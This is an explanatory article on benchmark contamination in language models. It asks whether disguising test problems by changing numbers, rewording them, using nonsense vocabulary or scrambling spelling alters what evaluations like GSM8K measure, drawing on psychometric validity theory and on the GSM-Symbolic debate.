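# Does disguising test problems to prevent memorisation change what an AI evaluation measures?

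## Why test problems are disguised, and what a score is supposed to show

Language models are programs that learn to produce text from very large collections of it. People judge their abilities mostly by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with known answers. Developers run a model on the problems and report the share it gets right as a measure of some ability. GSM8K, one of the most widely used benchmarks, consists of school word problems in arithmetic. HumanEval consists of short programming exercises, marked by running the model's code against tests.

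When a test's questions and answers are public, anyone can check a reported score, but the questions or answers can also end up in a later model's training data, which researchers call contamination. A contaminated model may answer correctly because the question was in its training data, in which case its score doesn't show how well it would do on new questions. Evaluators therefore disguise problems by changing the numbers, rewording the sentences, replacing familiar words with nonsense, scrambling the spelling or writing new problems of the same kind. The aim is to make a remembered answer useless while keeping the method of solution the same. Scores often drop, but the drop doesn't necessarily measure how much of the old score came from memory, because a disguised problem can also be harder to read or require an ability that ordinary work never needs.

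### How test items reach training data

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists four ways that test questions can get into a model's training data. Developers who collect text from the web may pick up a benchmark's own files, or they may pick up blog posts, teaching materials and solution write-ups that discuss its questions. The worked examples that teach a model to follow instructions may include questions like those in the benchmark. And some developers deliberately add test items to raise their leaderboard ranking. Deleting exact copies does not solve the problem, because paraphrases, discussion records and synthetic data can still hint at the answer (*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, 2026).

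The most direct evidence of memorisation comes from models that recite test questions. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave four base models (models that have had only the first, text-predicting stage of training) a few solved examples and one test question, then let them keep writing past the answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other questions from the same test, often in their published order and with their answers, though none of them was in its input. It reproduced the complete question and answer for 96.3% of HumanEval and 80.1% of GSM8K, compared with 9.1% and 0.8% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base.

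Qin and colleagues marked every recited item wrong to see how much recitation might have raised the scores. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, moving it from first to last among the four models, and its GSM8K score fell from 91.21 to 17.21. This correction is harsh, because the model could presumably have solved many of the recited problems anyway (they are school arithmetic). The true inflation on GSM8K is therefore somewhere between 0 and 74 points, and knowing which problems the model recited is not enough to narrow that range.

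A more precise estimate of how much contamination raises scores requires an experiment in which researchers contaminate a model deliberately. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that a model averaged 53.27% on six benchmarks after additional training that included three copies of them, compared with 42.47% after a similar amount of training without them. Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, made a more controlled comparison using 2,048 invented tasks, each with four possible answers and no way of working out which was right. Singh trained two copies of a model, giving each the answers to a different half of the tasks. Exposure to the answers added between 3.2 and 10.7 percentage points, and task difficulty can't explain the gain because the two copies were compared on the same tasks.

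A disguise removes such gains only if it changes what the model has stored. For *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (2026), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues trained small models from scratch on text that included many copies of MATH, a set of competition problems. Scores rose sharply at around 100 copies, but fell to almost zero when the researchers reworded the problems or changed their numbers. In Singh's experiment, almost all of the gains remained after rewording, at 3.2 to 10.3 points. The results probably differ because Schaeffer's models had stored long strings of text and could not do mathematics, whereas Singh's had learned to link a label to an answer, and rewording left that link intact.

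### Remembering the item and knowing its subject

Memorisation here means answering from earlier exposure to the test item. One GSM8K question states that Jerica is twice Louis' age. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) suggests giving a model only the words "Jerica is". If the model continues with "twice Louis' age", the question was very probably in its training data, since general knowledge would not supply that fact about Jerica.

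Background knowledge is what a model knows about the subject of a problem, apart from having seen the item. A question about the price of three dozen eggs assumes the model knows that a dozen is twelve. A model that learned this from recipes has in a sense memorised it, but nobody would call using it cheating. The practical way to tell background knowledge from memorised items is to check whether the benefit extends to questions the model has not seen. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted randomly chosen test items into training data, some once and some up to 256 times. On several benchmarks, a single copy was enough to raise accuracy on the inserted items. Accuracy on held-out items mostly did not improve, and on one benchmark it fell.

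Training items that pose the same task as a test item in different words can be hard to classify. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched for such equivalents in the published training data of a model called Olmo 3. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises. Standard filters, all applied together, removed under 1% of the MBPP equivalents the researchers had confirmed. One example, flattening a nested list, is so routine in programming that it is hard to say whether a model that has seen it elsewhere has been exposed to the test item or has just learned Python.

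The same group then trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the items in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on that half and by about as much on the other half, which the model had not seen in any form. Accuracy on a related test of detective puzzles stayed flat, but the model already scored near chance on that test, so the comparison is weak. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation. The model has learned something beyond the individual items, but it may be of little use outside that benchmark. Changing the numbers in the problems would probably not reveal this, and neither would writing new problems to the same pattern.

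### One problem in six versions

One of the GSM8K questions that ERNIE reproduced from memory is very short, which makes it convenient for comparing disguises. Every version in the table ends with a request for the total.

| Version | The problem | Answer | What it keeps | What it removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A robe takes 2 bolts of blue fiber and half that much white fiber. | 3 | | |
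| New numbers | A robe takes 6 bolts of blue fiber and half that much white fiber. | 9 | Wording and method | The remembered answer |
| Reworded | To sew one robe, a tailor needs two bolts of blue cloth, plus white cloth in half that quantity. | 3 | Numbers, method and answer | The remembered sentence |
| Nonsense vocabulary | A florp takes 2 daxes of zib wug and half that much mub wug. | 3 | Numbers and the relations between things | Familiar words, and what the model knows about robes and cloth |
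| Scrambled spelling | E rubi tekis 2 bults uf blai fobir end helf thet mach whoti fobir. | 3 | The whole problem, for a solver who can undo the rule | Familiar strings of letters |
| Freshly generated | A baker mixes 8 cups of rye flour with a quarter as much wheat flour. | 10 | The type of problem and roughly its level | Any one-to-one link with a published item |

The scrambled version replaces each vowel with the next one, so a becomes e and u becomes a. This makes more sense in puzzles about an unfamiliar language, where the task is already to work out strange words, than in English sentences. The freshly generated problem is a disguise only in a loose sense, since it replaces the original rather than hiding it.

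The disguises get more thorough as you read down the last column, and they also take away things other than memory of the item. A model that solves the robe problem but fails the florp version may have been reciting the original, or it may have understood it, partly because it knows what robes are made of.

### What a score is supposed to show

Psychologists had to consider what test scores show long before language models existed, because they wanted to test traits, such as personality, that nobody can observe directly. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) is the founding paper on construct validity. A construct is the ability or trait that a test is meant to measure, and construct validity is the extent to which scores support claims about it. Testing specialists traditionally treated construct validity as one kind of validity among several. Messick argued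 in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* that this division was fragmented, and brought the kinds together under the broader problem of what a score means.

A test can misrepresent its construct by leaving part of it out, which is called construct underrepresentation. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. Such an exam uses numbers that suit arithmetic by hand, so a good result does not predict how a language model will cope with large numbers. The textbook chapter *Unified validity and threats* describes the opposite fault, in which something other than the construct affects the score. This is called construct-irrelevant difficulty when it makes the test harder, as undoing the vowel rule in the table does if the construct is arithmetic. Contamination is the same kind of fault, except that it makes items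 easier.

According to Bean and colleagues, GSM8K is supposed to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning, but its creators attribute its difficulty to reading comprehension as well as logic. Suppose a rewording makes the robe problem harder to read, and scores fall. The rewording has added irrelevant difficulty if the test is meant to measure only mathematical reasoning. But if reading comprehension is part of the ability being measured, the rewording has tested that part more severely, and we can't tell from the scores which view is right.

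One way around the argument is to check how well test scores predict a separate outcome that matters, which is called criterion validity. *Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement* describes how theorists in the first half of the twentieth century treated validity as a statistical index of how well test scores predicted scores on a criterion. For a language model, the obvious criterion is performance on natural tasks, which arise in real use and were not built as tests, such as writing a database query an analyst needs.

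Ecological validity is harder to define, because its meaning has changed. The psychologist Egon Brunswik introduced the term for the correlation between a cue that reaches the senses and a fact about the surroundings. For example, things that appear higher up in a photograph tend to be further away. *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments* (Brunswik, 1956) cites preliminary figures from magazine pictures, in which the correlation with distance was about 0.6 for vertical position in the picture and about 0.2 for the brightness of a spot.

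Brunswik used a different term, representative design, for sampling an experiment's situations from those that people actually meet, much as a pollster samples voters. In one study an assistant repeatedly stopped a student during her ordinary day and asked her to judge the size of whatever she was looking at. Over 93 such situations, her estimates correlated with the measured sizes at about 0.99 (on a logarithmic scale). No single laboratory arrangement could have shown how closely her estimates matched real sizes in daily life.

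Later psychologists treated the two ideas as one. Holleman, Hooge and colleagues report in *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems* (2020) that "ecological validity" now usually means that an experiment resembles the "real world", and that people who use the phrase seldom explain what they mean by either term. They advise naming the particular context of interest. Once that context is named, "ecological validity" can be used in its modern sense, to mean how well a test's tasks and conditions represent those in which people use the ability.

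In Brunswik's older sense of the term, if a test score is treated as a cue, its ecological validity is its correlation with performance on natural tasks, which is the same as criterion validity. A test can predict performance on tasks it doesn't resemble. For example, a test full of invented words such as "florp" and "dax" looks nothing like office work, but it might still rank models by how well they do office work. Finding out whether it does requires data on both.

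Such data are rare. For *Measuring what Matters*, 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences up to 2024. Only 53.4% of the papers presented any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. Most (78.2%) defined the ability being tested, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. Just 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, while 40.7% relied at least partly on tasks constructed for the benchmark.

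Bean and colleagues' detailed counts show that only 23 of the 445 papers they reviewed, about one in twenty, compared a benchmark's results with results from a more realistic setting. Their reported figure for such comparisons, the one closest to criterion validity, is 31.2%, but most of the papers it includes (119) were counted because the reviewers considered the benchmark itself realistic. The exact percentages deserve some caution because agreement between reviewers who coded the same paper was moderate (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect) and the review left out benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper.

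For most benchmarks, nobody has established how well even the original score predicts performance on natural tasks. We therefore can't assume that the original is a sound measure that a disguise spoils, or that the disguised version is sounder because memory helps less. For each kind of disguise that lowers scores, we need to know whether the lower score is a better estimate of the ability people care about.

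## What a lower score on the disguised version can mean

A model that solves the robe problem but fails the florp version may have been reciting the original or relying on what it knows about cloth. It may also have lost track of the nonsense words while reading. The florp version may be harder, since it is no longer obvious that zib wug and mub wug can be added together. Or the difference may be luck, if the model solves each version about half the time.

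Over a whole benchmark, all five can contribute to a fall in the score, and each needs a different comparison to isolate it.

| Source of the fall | Comparison that helps to isolate it |
|---|---|
| Memorised answers no longer help | Apply the same disguise to problems nobody has published, or test a model that has not seen the originals |
| Background knowledge no longer helps | Compare unpublished problems in which knowing the subject helps with unpublished problems about unnamed quantities |
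| Unfamiliar text takes more effort to read | Give both versions to people who have seen neither, and look for misreadings in the model's solutions |
| The disguise has changed the problem itself | Put the new version back into ordinary words and check that its difficulty matches the original's |
| Chance | Repeat the runs, and make several disguised versions of each problem |

The parts of the drop don't add up exactly, because they interact. A model that recites an answer doesn't need to read the problem closely. When a disguise stops the recitation, the model has to interpret the unfamiliar wording as well as do the arithmetic.

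Human solvers can show whether the disguised version is harder for people, but models may struggle with different kinds of text. Examining the model's errors is a more direct check. Cronbach and Meehl recommended watching people work through a test, because a low score on a mathematics test means something different if people often misread the questions. They cite a Navy aptitude test on relative movement that turned out to involve both spatial visualisation and mathematical reasoning. An evaluator can similarly read a model's written working and count how many of the new errors start with a misread florp. This evidence is only suggestive, because the working doesn't always show how the model actually reached its answer.

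### Subtracting the fall on unpublished problems

Unpublished problems give the most useful comparison, because a model can't have memorised them. They are scarce, though some linguistics olympiad puzzles qualify. An evaluator applies the same disguise to published and unpublished problems of the same kind, and uses the fall in score on the unpublished ones to estimate how far the score on the published ones would have fallen without memorised answers. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

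| | Original version (% right) | Disguised version (% right) | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published problems | 80 | 68 | 12 |
| Unpublished problems | 74 | 65 | 9 |

The disguise lowers the score by 12 points on the published problems and 9 on the unpublished ones, which leaves about 3 points attributable to memorised answers. An evaluator who tested only the published problems might have attributed all 12 points to contamination.

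The same four scores also fit another explanation. Even after the disguise, the model scores 3 points higher on the published problems than on the unpublished ones. If the published problems are slightly easier, that explains the gap, and memory added 3 points. But if the two sets are equally hard, the disguise must have left some of the benefit of memory in place, and memory added the full 6 points between 80 and 74. This is a real possibility, because rewording removed almost none of the gain from contamination in Singh's experiment. To decide between the two explanations, an evaluator needs separate evidence about difficulty, such as the scores of a model whose training ended before the published problems appeared.

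Difficulty also affects how many points a disguise takes off a model's score. Suppose a disguise multiplies the odds of a right answer by 0.6 on every problem. On problems that a model gets right 90% of the time, the odds fall from 9 to 5.4, and accuracy drops by about 6 points. On problems that it gets right 60% of the time, the odds fall from 1.5 to 0.9, and accuracy drops by about 13 points. If the published problems were the harder set, the evaluator would subtract 6 from 13 and attribute 7 points to memorisation when there was none. So the two sets should be similarly difficult before disguising, or the evaluator should compare the proportional drop in odds instead of the drop in percentage points.

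The other main assumption is that, apart from its effect on memory, the disguise harms both sides of the comparison equally. This is especially doubtful when the comparison is between a contaminated model and a clean one on the same problems. *Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (2025) describes an experiment in which three models had to find the most probable combination of outcomes. The outcomes were given ten different kinds of label, but the underlying task stayed the same. GPT-4.1-mini was about equally accurate with every kind of label, Llama3.3-70B varied somewhat, and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B lost a lot of accuracy on some of them. An evaluator who used GPT-4.1-mini as the clean model and Qwen as the suspect might mistake the effect of the labels on Qwen for memorisation. Using two copies of one model, like those Singh trained, avoids most of this problem, but evaluators can rarely get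 such a pair for a commercial model.

The 3-point estimate in the example could also be due to chance. If each set has 400 problems, and the model's result changes between versions, in either direction, on a little under a quarter of them, the standard error of the estimate is about 3.3 points. The data are then compatible with a true value anywhere from roughly -4 to 10 points. Reducing the standard error to 1 point would take about 4,500 problems in each set. Repeated runs reduce the effect of randomness in the model's answers, but they don't make up for having too few problems.

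### Which changes leave the difficulty alone

Organisations that test people have long needed several versions of each test, because candidates pass questions on to one another. Two versions are parallel forms if every candidate has the same expected score on both and the scores are equally precise. Testing agencies don't assume that their forms are parallel, so they adjust the scores for differences in difficulty. This is called equating, and it requires either people who take both forms or questions that appear in both. A benchmark and its disguised version are also two forms of a test, and an evaluator who attributes the difference in scores to contamination is assuming that they are parallel. Evaluators could instead estimate the difference in difficulty by giving both versions to clean models.

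*Using Automated Processes to Generate Test Items* (Gierl and Lai, 2013) explains automatic item generation, in which a computer fills in a template to make many forms. GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that varies the names and numbers in GSM8K problems, works like this. People who design templates distinguish radicals, the features of a problem that affect its difficulty, from incidentals, which can change without affecting it. In the robe problem, the colours are presumably incidentals. The number of bolts looks like one too, and changing it from 2 to 6 probably makes no difference. But changing it to 7 would bring in half bolts, so the solver would need fractions.

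In *A Feasibility Study of On-the-Fly Item Generation in Adaptive Testing*, Bejar, Lawless and colleagues (2003) wrote templates for the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), a graduate school admission test. In one of the original questions, a centimetre on a map represents 30 kilometres, and candidates must say whether two cities 2,000 kilometres apart are more than 60 centimetres apart on the map. The template changes the units, scale and distances, but sets the comparison figure so that the map distance is always a little larger, which keeps the difficulty steady.

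The generated questions performed similarly, and scores on an experimental test that used them matched ordinary GRE scores about as closely as scores from two sittings of the GRE match each other. This is good evidence for the method, although the researchers had already discarded templates whose questions seemed to vary too much. However, this template would be useless as a disguise for language models because the right answer is always the first option, so a model that had memorised the option for one version would get every version right.

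Other results for adults are similar. *An Analysis of Similarities in Item Functioning* found that variants of GRE antonym and analogy questions had very similar difficulty. Chen, Zilles and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of discrete and continuous parameter variation on difficulty*, analysed students' results on more than 300 question templates from four university courses in science and engineering. In most cases, changing the values in a template made no significant difference to difficulty. The exceptions tended to be features with fewer than ten possible values, since these sometimes changed the set-up of the problem, such as by making a force point down instead of up. The cause was generally easy to see once the researchers had the data, which suggests that evaluators should test a disguise on clean solvers before relying on it.

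Children are more sensitive to the story around a problem. In *Establishing Cognitive Item Models for Fair and Theory-Grounded Automatic Item Generation*, Sonnleitner, Bernard and colleagues (2025) used 48 templates to generate 612 mathematics questions, most of them based on pictures, for Luxembourg's national school tests. The data covered 35,058 pupils in Grades 1, 3 and 5. The designers decided in advance which features should affect difficulty (radicals) and which should not (incidentals). For example, they expected sorting objects in descending order to be harder than sorting them in ascending order, but they expected the setting, such as which objects the pupils had to sort, to make no difference.

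The setting often affected a problem's difficulty. In questions about numbers and operations, the effect was statistically significant for 6 of 7 templates in Grade 1 and 7 of 8 in Grade 3, but only 2 of 8 in Grade 5. In questions about space and shape, the share fell from half of the templates in Grade 1 to a quarter in Grade 5. With samples this large, some of these effects may be small. Still, experienced teachers and test designers had chosen the settings believing they would make no difference, so an evaluator who assumes that a new story leaves a problem's difficulty unchanged could easily be wrong too.

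The change with age also gives a reason to doubt the assumption of equal effects. Older pupils seem to need less help from a familiar setting, possibly because they have practised the mathematics until it is automatic. If language models are similar, a change of story will lower weak models' scores more than strong models', even when no model has memorised the problems. The experiment with labels also gives some evidence for this, though it included only three models.

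Psychologists call the general requirement measurement invariance, which means that people of equal ability have the same chance of answering a question correctly, whichever group they belong to. Sonnleitner and colleagues checked something close to this for individual features of their questions, and found that some features favoured pupils from particular cultural backgrounds, regardless of how well the pupils knew the language. Contamination breaks invariance on the original benchmark because a contaminated model is more likely to answer correctly than a clean model of equal ability. Disguising the questions may restore invariance, but it can also break it in a new way if two equally able models differ in how well they cope with nonsense words.

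### Why unusual text is hard for language models

Language models can do worse on disguised problems whether or not they have seen the originals, because their first stage of training teaches them to predict the next word in ordinary text. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predicted that models would therefore be more accurate when the right answer is a probable piece of text, even on tasks that follow a fixed rule, where probability shouldn't matter. It tested this with simple ciphers, among other tasks. The decoding procedure is the same whatever the message says, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when they were probable sentences and 13% when they were improbable sequences of words, according to *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025).

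In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of these tests on o1, which OpenAI had trained to work through problems step by step before answering. It did much better than earlier models, but its accuracy on the ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable. It had less difficulty with rare versions of familiar tasks. For example, o1 scored 99.9% when asked to make acronyms from the second letter of each word, compared with 100% on the usual first-letter version. However, it used far more tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) on the second-letter version.

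Current models are far stronger than o1, so these percentages are out of date. The token counts may stay useful for longer, because they can show that a disguise has made a problem harder even when a model scores close to 100% on both versions.

The cipher results concern improbable answers, but most disguises make the question improbable. The answer to the florp problem is still 3, though the model will probably have to write about florps while working it out. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) comes closer to measuring how a disguise affects reading. It tests models on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, with common words in some pairs and rare words in others. When models judged one type of passive sentence by answering yes or no, their average accuracy fell from 91.4% with common words to 76.2% with the rarest.

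The size of the drop depends partly on how researchers test the model. For one construction with "there" as the subject, accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell by 12.4 points with the rarest words. When the researchers instead compared the probabilities that models assigned to the two sentences, accuracy rose by 2.6 points. Results varied a lot between models, so the exact figures mean little, but the contrast suggests that the models still had the grammatical knowledge and had trouble using it to answer a direct question. Likewise, a model that scores lower on the florp version may still be able to do the arithmetic.

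Even rewording a problem in plain English can make it harder for a model. *Adam's Law* (2026) reports that models do better at mathematical reasoning and translation when the same request uses more common phrasing. The paper proves, under certain assumptions, that models assign higher probability to common phrasings, but the idea that this leads to better answers is a hypothesis based on experiments. If it holds, rewording a plainly written benchmark will tend to lower scores simply because the new phrasing will usually be less common.

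A lower score on the disguised version can also reflect the loss of familiar wording. A sentence that appears many times in a model's training data is very probable text for that model, which may make a published problem easier for it to work with even if it hasn't memorised the answer. A disguise removes this advantage along with any benefit from memorisation, and difference-in-differences would count both as memorisation.

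### Practice, coaching and retests

People who sit a test twice often have an advantage the second time, and their second score may reflect something different from the first. Messick gives the example of a sight-reading exam in music, meant to show how well candidates play a piece they have never seen. A candidate who has already practised the piece gives a rehearsed performance instead. Messick calls this construct-irrelevant easiness, a term that also fits contamination.

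Cronbach and Meehl saw retesting as a way to find out what a test measures, particularly if the researcher changes something between the two sittings. If a brief influence can change people's scores a lot, the scores are a poor guide to how those people typically behave. Cronbach and Meehl drew on the psychologist Harold Gulliksen's distinction between two effects of coaching. If coaching improves pupils' schoolwork as well as their scores, the higher scores reflect a real improvement. But a test is a poor measure of intellectual ability if its scores rise when coaching has improved only pupils' test-taking.

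Training on a benchmark can be coaching of either kind. Spiesberger and colleagues found that gains spread to unseen MuSR questions but apparently no further, which looks more like test practice than better reasoning. Practice at a benchmark's style of question also raises scores on unpublished problems in that style. If the disguise keeps the style, this gain is present in all four numbers, so the subtraction described above cancels it out. The 3 points left for memorised answers would then be a fair estimate of what the model gained from remembering particular items, but a much larger gain from coaching could go unnoticed. Finding that gain requires a different test of the same ability or, better, a measure of how well the model does real work.

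### From a disguised score to a decision

A score supports a conclusion only under certain assumptions, and the measurement theorist Michael Kane proposed setting these out as a chain of inferences. He compared the inferences to the spans of a bridge, because one weak inference can bring down the argument however strong the others are. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) adapts his approach to machine learning. An evaluator states the intended conclusion exactly, lists the conditions under which it would follow from the score, gathers evidence for and against each condition, and narrows the conclusion to what the evidence supports.

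Suppose an evaluator rewrites all of GSM8K in nonsense words and wants to use the scores to choose a model for an accounts department. The table applies the chain to this case. The first step comes from *Validation of educational assessments*, a guide to Kane's approach, and the others come from Freiesleben and Zezulka.

| Step | What the evaluator infers | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The marks reflect how well the model solved these problems | The marking recognises right answers in their disguised form |
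| Generalisation | The model would score about the same on more problems of this kind | It has not seen the problems, and they are a large and independent sample |
| Extrapolation | It would do about as well on other tests of school arithmetic | Results hold up in ordinary wording and under other disguises |
| Conceptualisation | It is good at mathematical reasoning | Problems in nonsense words capture what people mean by mathematical reasoning |
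| Decision | The department should use it | The score reflects its usefulness there, and choosing by score has no unfair or harmful effects |

Contamination undermines the generalisation step because the model has already seen the test. Disguising the problems is meant to fix this, but the fix can be incomplete, for example when the model has memorised something that survives the disguise. Disguising them can also create a new weakness, because an evaluator who mistakenly counts a hundred versions of the robe problem as a hundred independent problems will report a score with far too much confidence.

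Inferring real-world performance is often harder from a score on the disguised version than from a score on the original. A problem about robes at least resembles the problems that people meet in school or at work. If the robes become "florps", the inference depends on evidence that models which do well on problems with nonsense words also do well on problems in plain English. A disguised test may therefore reliably measure an ability that few people want to know about.

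Freiesleben and Zezulka's main example shows how evidence can narrow down what a lower score means. ImageNet is a benchmark in which models identify what is in a photograph, and researchers had used the same test images for years. When a later team collected new images by the same procedure, models did about 11% to 14% worse. The team concluded that its images differed slightly from the originals in unintended ways. Years of tuning models to the old images could also have produced a gap, but that gap should have grown, or at least not shrunk, over time. Instead, it was smaller for newer and more accurate models.

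The models stayed in the same order, so the results still support claims about which models are better at recognising images, though not about their exact accuracy. Evaluators using disguised benchmarks could likewise report only rankings. *Item Cloning Variation and the Impact on the Parameters of Response Models* (Lathrop and Cheng, 2016) reports simulations in which unrecognised differences in difficulty among versions of a question distorted the estimates for the questions but had little effect on the estimates of people's ability. This suggests that rankings could still be useful if some disguised problems are harder than others for every model. But if the disguise is harder for particular models, as unfamiliar labels were for Qwen2.5-7B, those models will fall in the ranking for a reason that may have nothing to do with arithmetic.

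Whether that reason should count depends on the decision being made. Messick points out that if a job requires reading skill as well as subject knowledge, making a test hard to read may help it predict job performance, even though it makes the test a worse measure of the knowledge alone. An accounts department whose records are full of unexplained codes and abbreviations might do well to choose a model that can handle invented words like "florps".

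## Changing the numbers and names in school mathematics

Changing the numbers in a word problem is the simplest disguise that makes a memorised answer wrong. Most experiments of this kind use GSM8K, and the best known, GSM-Symbolic, started an argument about whether language models can reason at all.

### Fifty versions of each question

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates. For each question they marked the names and numbers that could vary, the values each could take, and the conditions those values had to meet. A template of this kind for the robe problem might look like this:

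> A {garment} takes {x} bolts of {colour 1} fiber and half that much {colour 2} fiber. How many bolts in total does it take?
>
> Conditions: x is an even number from 2 to 20, and the colours differ.
>
> Answer: x + x/2

Many of the real templates have a condition like the one on x, so that the answer is a whole number. The researchers generated 50 variants from each template, making 50 tests of 100 questions each. They checked ten variants per template by hand and reviewed any question that fewer than two models answered correctly.

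GSM-Symbolic tested 25 models, with eight solved examples in each prompt. Of these, 21 scored higher on the original questions than they typically did on the variants. Gemma2-9b, a small Google model, got 87% of the originals right and averaged 79.1% on the variants, while GPT-4o scored 95% and 94.9%. When only the names changed, models scored about as well on the originals as they typically did on the variants, so most of the drop came from the new numbers.

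Mirzadeh and colleagues offered contamination as one explanation. They also hypothesised that "current LLMs [large language models] are not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead try to reproduce steps from their training data. By logical reasoning, they meant using logical steps to reach a goal that is new to the solver.

The contrast between changing names and changing numbers is weaker evidence of memorisation than it looks. Changing the names leaves the answer the same, so a model that had memorised the answer could still use it. Changing the numbers makes the memorised answer useless, but it can also make the arithmetic harder. Lower scores after the numbers change could therefore come from memorisation, harder arithmetic or both.

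### What 100 questions can show

A score on 100 questions is not very precise. For a model with a true accuracy of 90%, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{100}} = 0.03$$

or 3 percentage points, so the model could easily score anywhere from 84% to 96%. At 50% accuracy the standard error is 5 points. Getting it down to 1 point for the 90% model would take 900 questions. Generating more variants doesn't help much, because the original score still depends on 100 questions.

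Mirzadeh and colleagues treated the original score as exact and tested whether the variant scores could plausibly average the same. An average over 50 tests is very stable, so even small gaps came out as significant. Ivanova and colleagues objected in 2025 that the original score is an estimate too. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under their critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. They argue that someone who understands a school problem will get it right practically every time, whatever names it uses, so inconsistent answers are evidence against understanding.

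The inconsistency is no larger than chance would produce. Gemma2-9b's scores on the 50 variant tests had a standard deviation of 3 points. If it had a 79% chance of getting each question right, the standard deviation would have been about 4. A solver that understands the problems but occasionally slips could produce the same spread. Whether occasional slips rule out "genuine" reasoning depends on how that term is defined, so more testing won't settle it.

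### Allowing for the difficulty of each question

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment on 20 of the models, all of them with published weights and none with more than 27 billion parameters. Some of the 100 questions are much harder than others, and the 50 variants of one question don't amount to 50 independent pieces of evidence. The researchers dealt with this by fitting a mixed-effects logistic regression to each model's answers:

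$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 V_{ij} + u_i$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the probability that the model correctly answers version $j$ of question $i$, so the left side is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. $V_{ij}$ is 0 for the original and 1 for a variant. The random intercept $u_i$ gives each question its own difficulty, which the original shares with all its variants, so $\beta_1$ measures how much the new names and numbers shift the odds. The odds ratio is $e^{\beta_1}$, and a value of 1 means no change, while 0.5 means the odds have halved. To measure each estimate's uncertainty, the researchers refitted the regression on 2,000 random resamples of the 100 templates.

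Only 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change. With 20 tests, some results may be significant by chance, and after correcting for this, only the change for phi-2 remained significant. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, scored 60% on the original problems and 39.7% on the variants.

The other models may also have been affected. In Długosz and colleagues' figures, 19 of the 20 models did worse on the variants, and the average score fell by 5.3 points. However, the models all answered the same questions, so their results are not independent. If the original questions happened to have easy numbers, every model would tend to do worse on the variants. The figures suggest that the variants were somewhat harder for small models in general, but for most individual models the fall could be due to chance.

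The repeat also casts doubt on the largest fall in the 2024 results, 24.4 points for Gemma-7b. Długosz and colleagues measured a fall of 0.3 points for the same model. The larger figure looks like the result of a copying error, because Mirzadeh and colleagues' table gives Gemma-7b and its instruction-following version the same variant score, 25.6%, although they scored 50% and 33% on the original problems.

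### Larger numbers and other prompts

Mirzadeh and colleagues tried to keep the numbers close to those in GSM8K, but they had to widen the ranges a little to get enough variants from each template. They judged the difference too small to matter. Długosz and colleagues compared the integers in GSM8K and the variants with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The variants had larger numbers, and the gap was 0.12, which means that for some cut-off, the share of integers at or below it is 12 percentage points lower in the variants.

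Slightly harder arithmetic can lower a model's score because errors accumulate over a problem. When Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the calculations that Gemma2-9b-it wrote out in its answers, 98.9% were right on GSM8K and 98.3% on GSM-Symbolic. For a problem with four calculations, the chance of getting them all right would drop from 95.7% to 93.4%. That 2.3-point drop is about two-thirds of the 3.4-point fall that Długosz and colleagues measured for this model.

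The re-analysis accounted for number size by adding a second term to the regression, the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the integers in the question. For the robe problem, this sum is 0.3 with 2 bolts, 0.8 with 6 and 2.8 with 600. Of the eight models that had shown a significant change, only phi-2, gemma-2-9b, Mathstral-7B and Llama-3-8B still did with the added term.

However, an effect can lose significance without shrinking much. Phi-3.5-mini's odds ratio moved from 0.33 to 0.59, so number size seems to explain much of its fall. Gemma-2b's odds ratio barely moved, from 0.42 to 0.49, and may have lost significance mostly because the larger regression gives less certain estimates.

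Długosz and colleagues also ran the eight models with four other prompts. Two showed solutions in differently worded English, and two asked for a Python function, which the researchers ran to get the answer. For five of the models, the variants made no significant difference under any of the new prompts. Phi-2 had earlier fallen 20 points on the variants, but with the simpler Python prompt, where the computer did the arithmetic, it scored 63% on the originals and 66.6% on the variants.

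When phi-2 had to write a program, its score on the original problems went up slightly. The score should have fallen if the model had been reciting memorised answers, so trouble with arithmetic is the likelier explanation for its drop on the altered problems. That drop remained after adjusting for the size of the numbers, but the adjustment ignores fractions, decimals and the kind of calculation involved. For gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, the researchers could find no explanation except patterns learned from training data.

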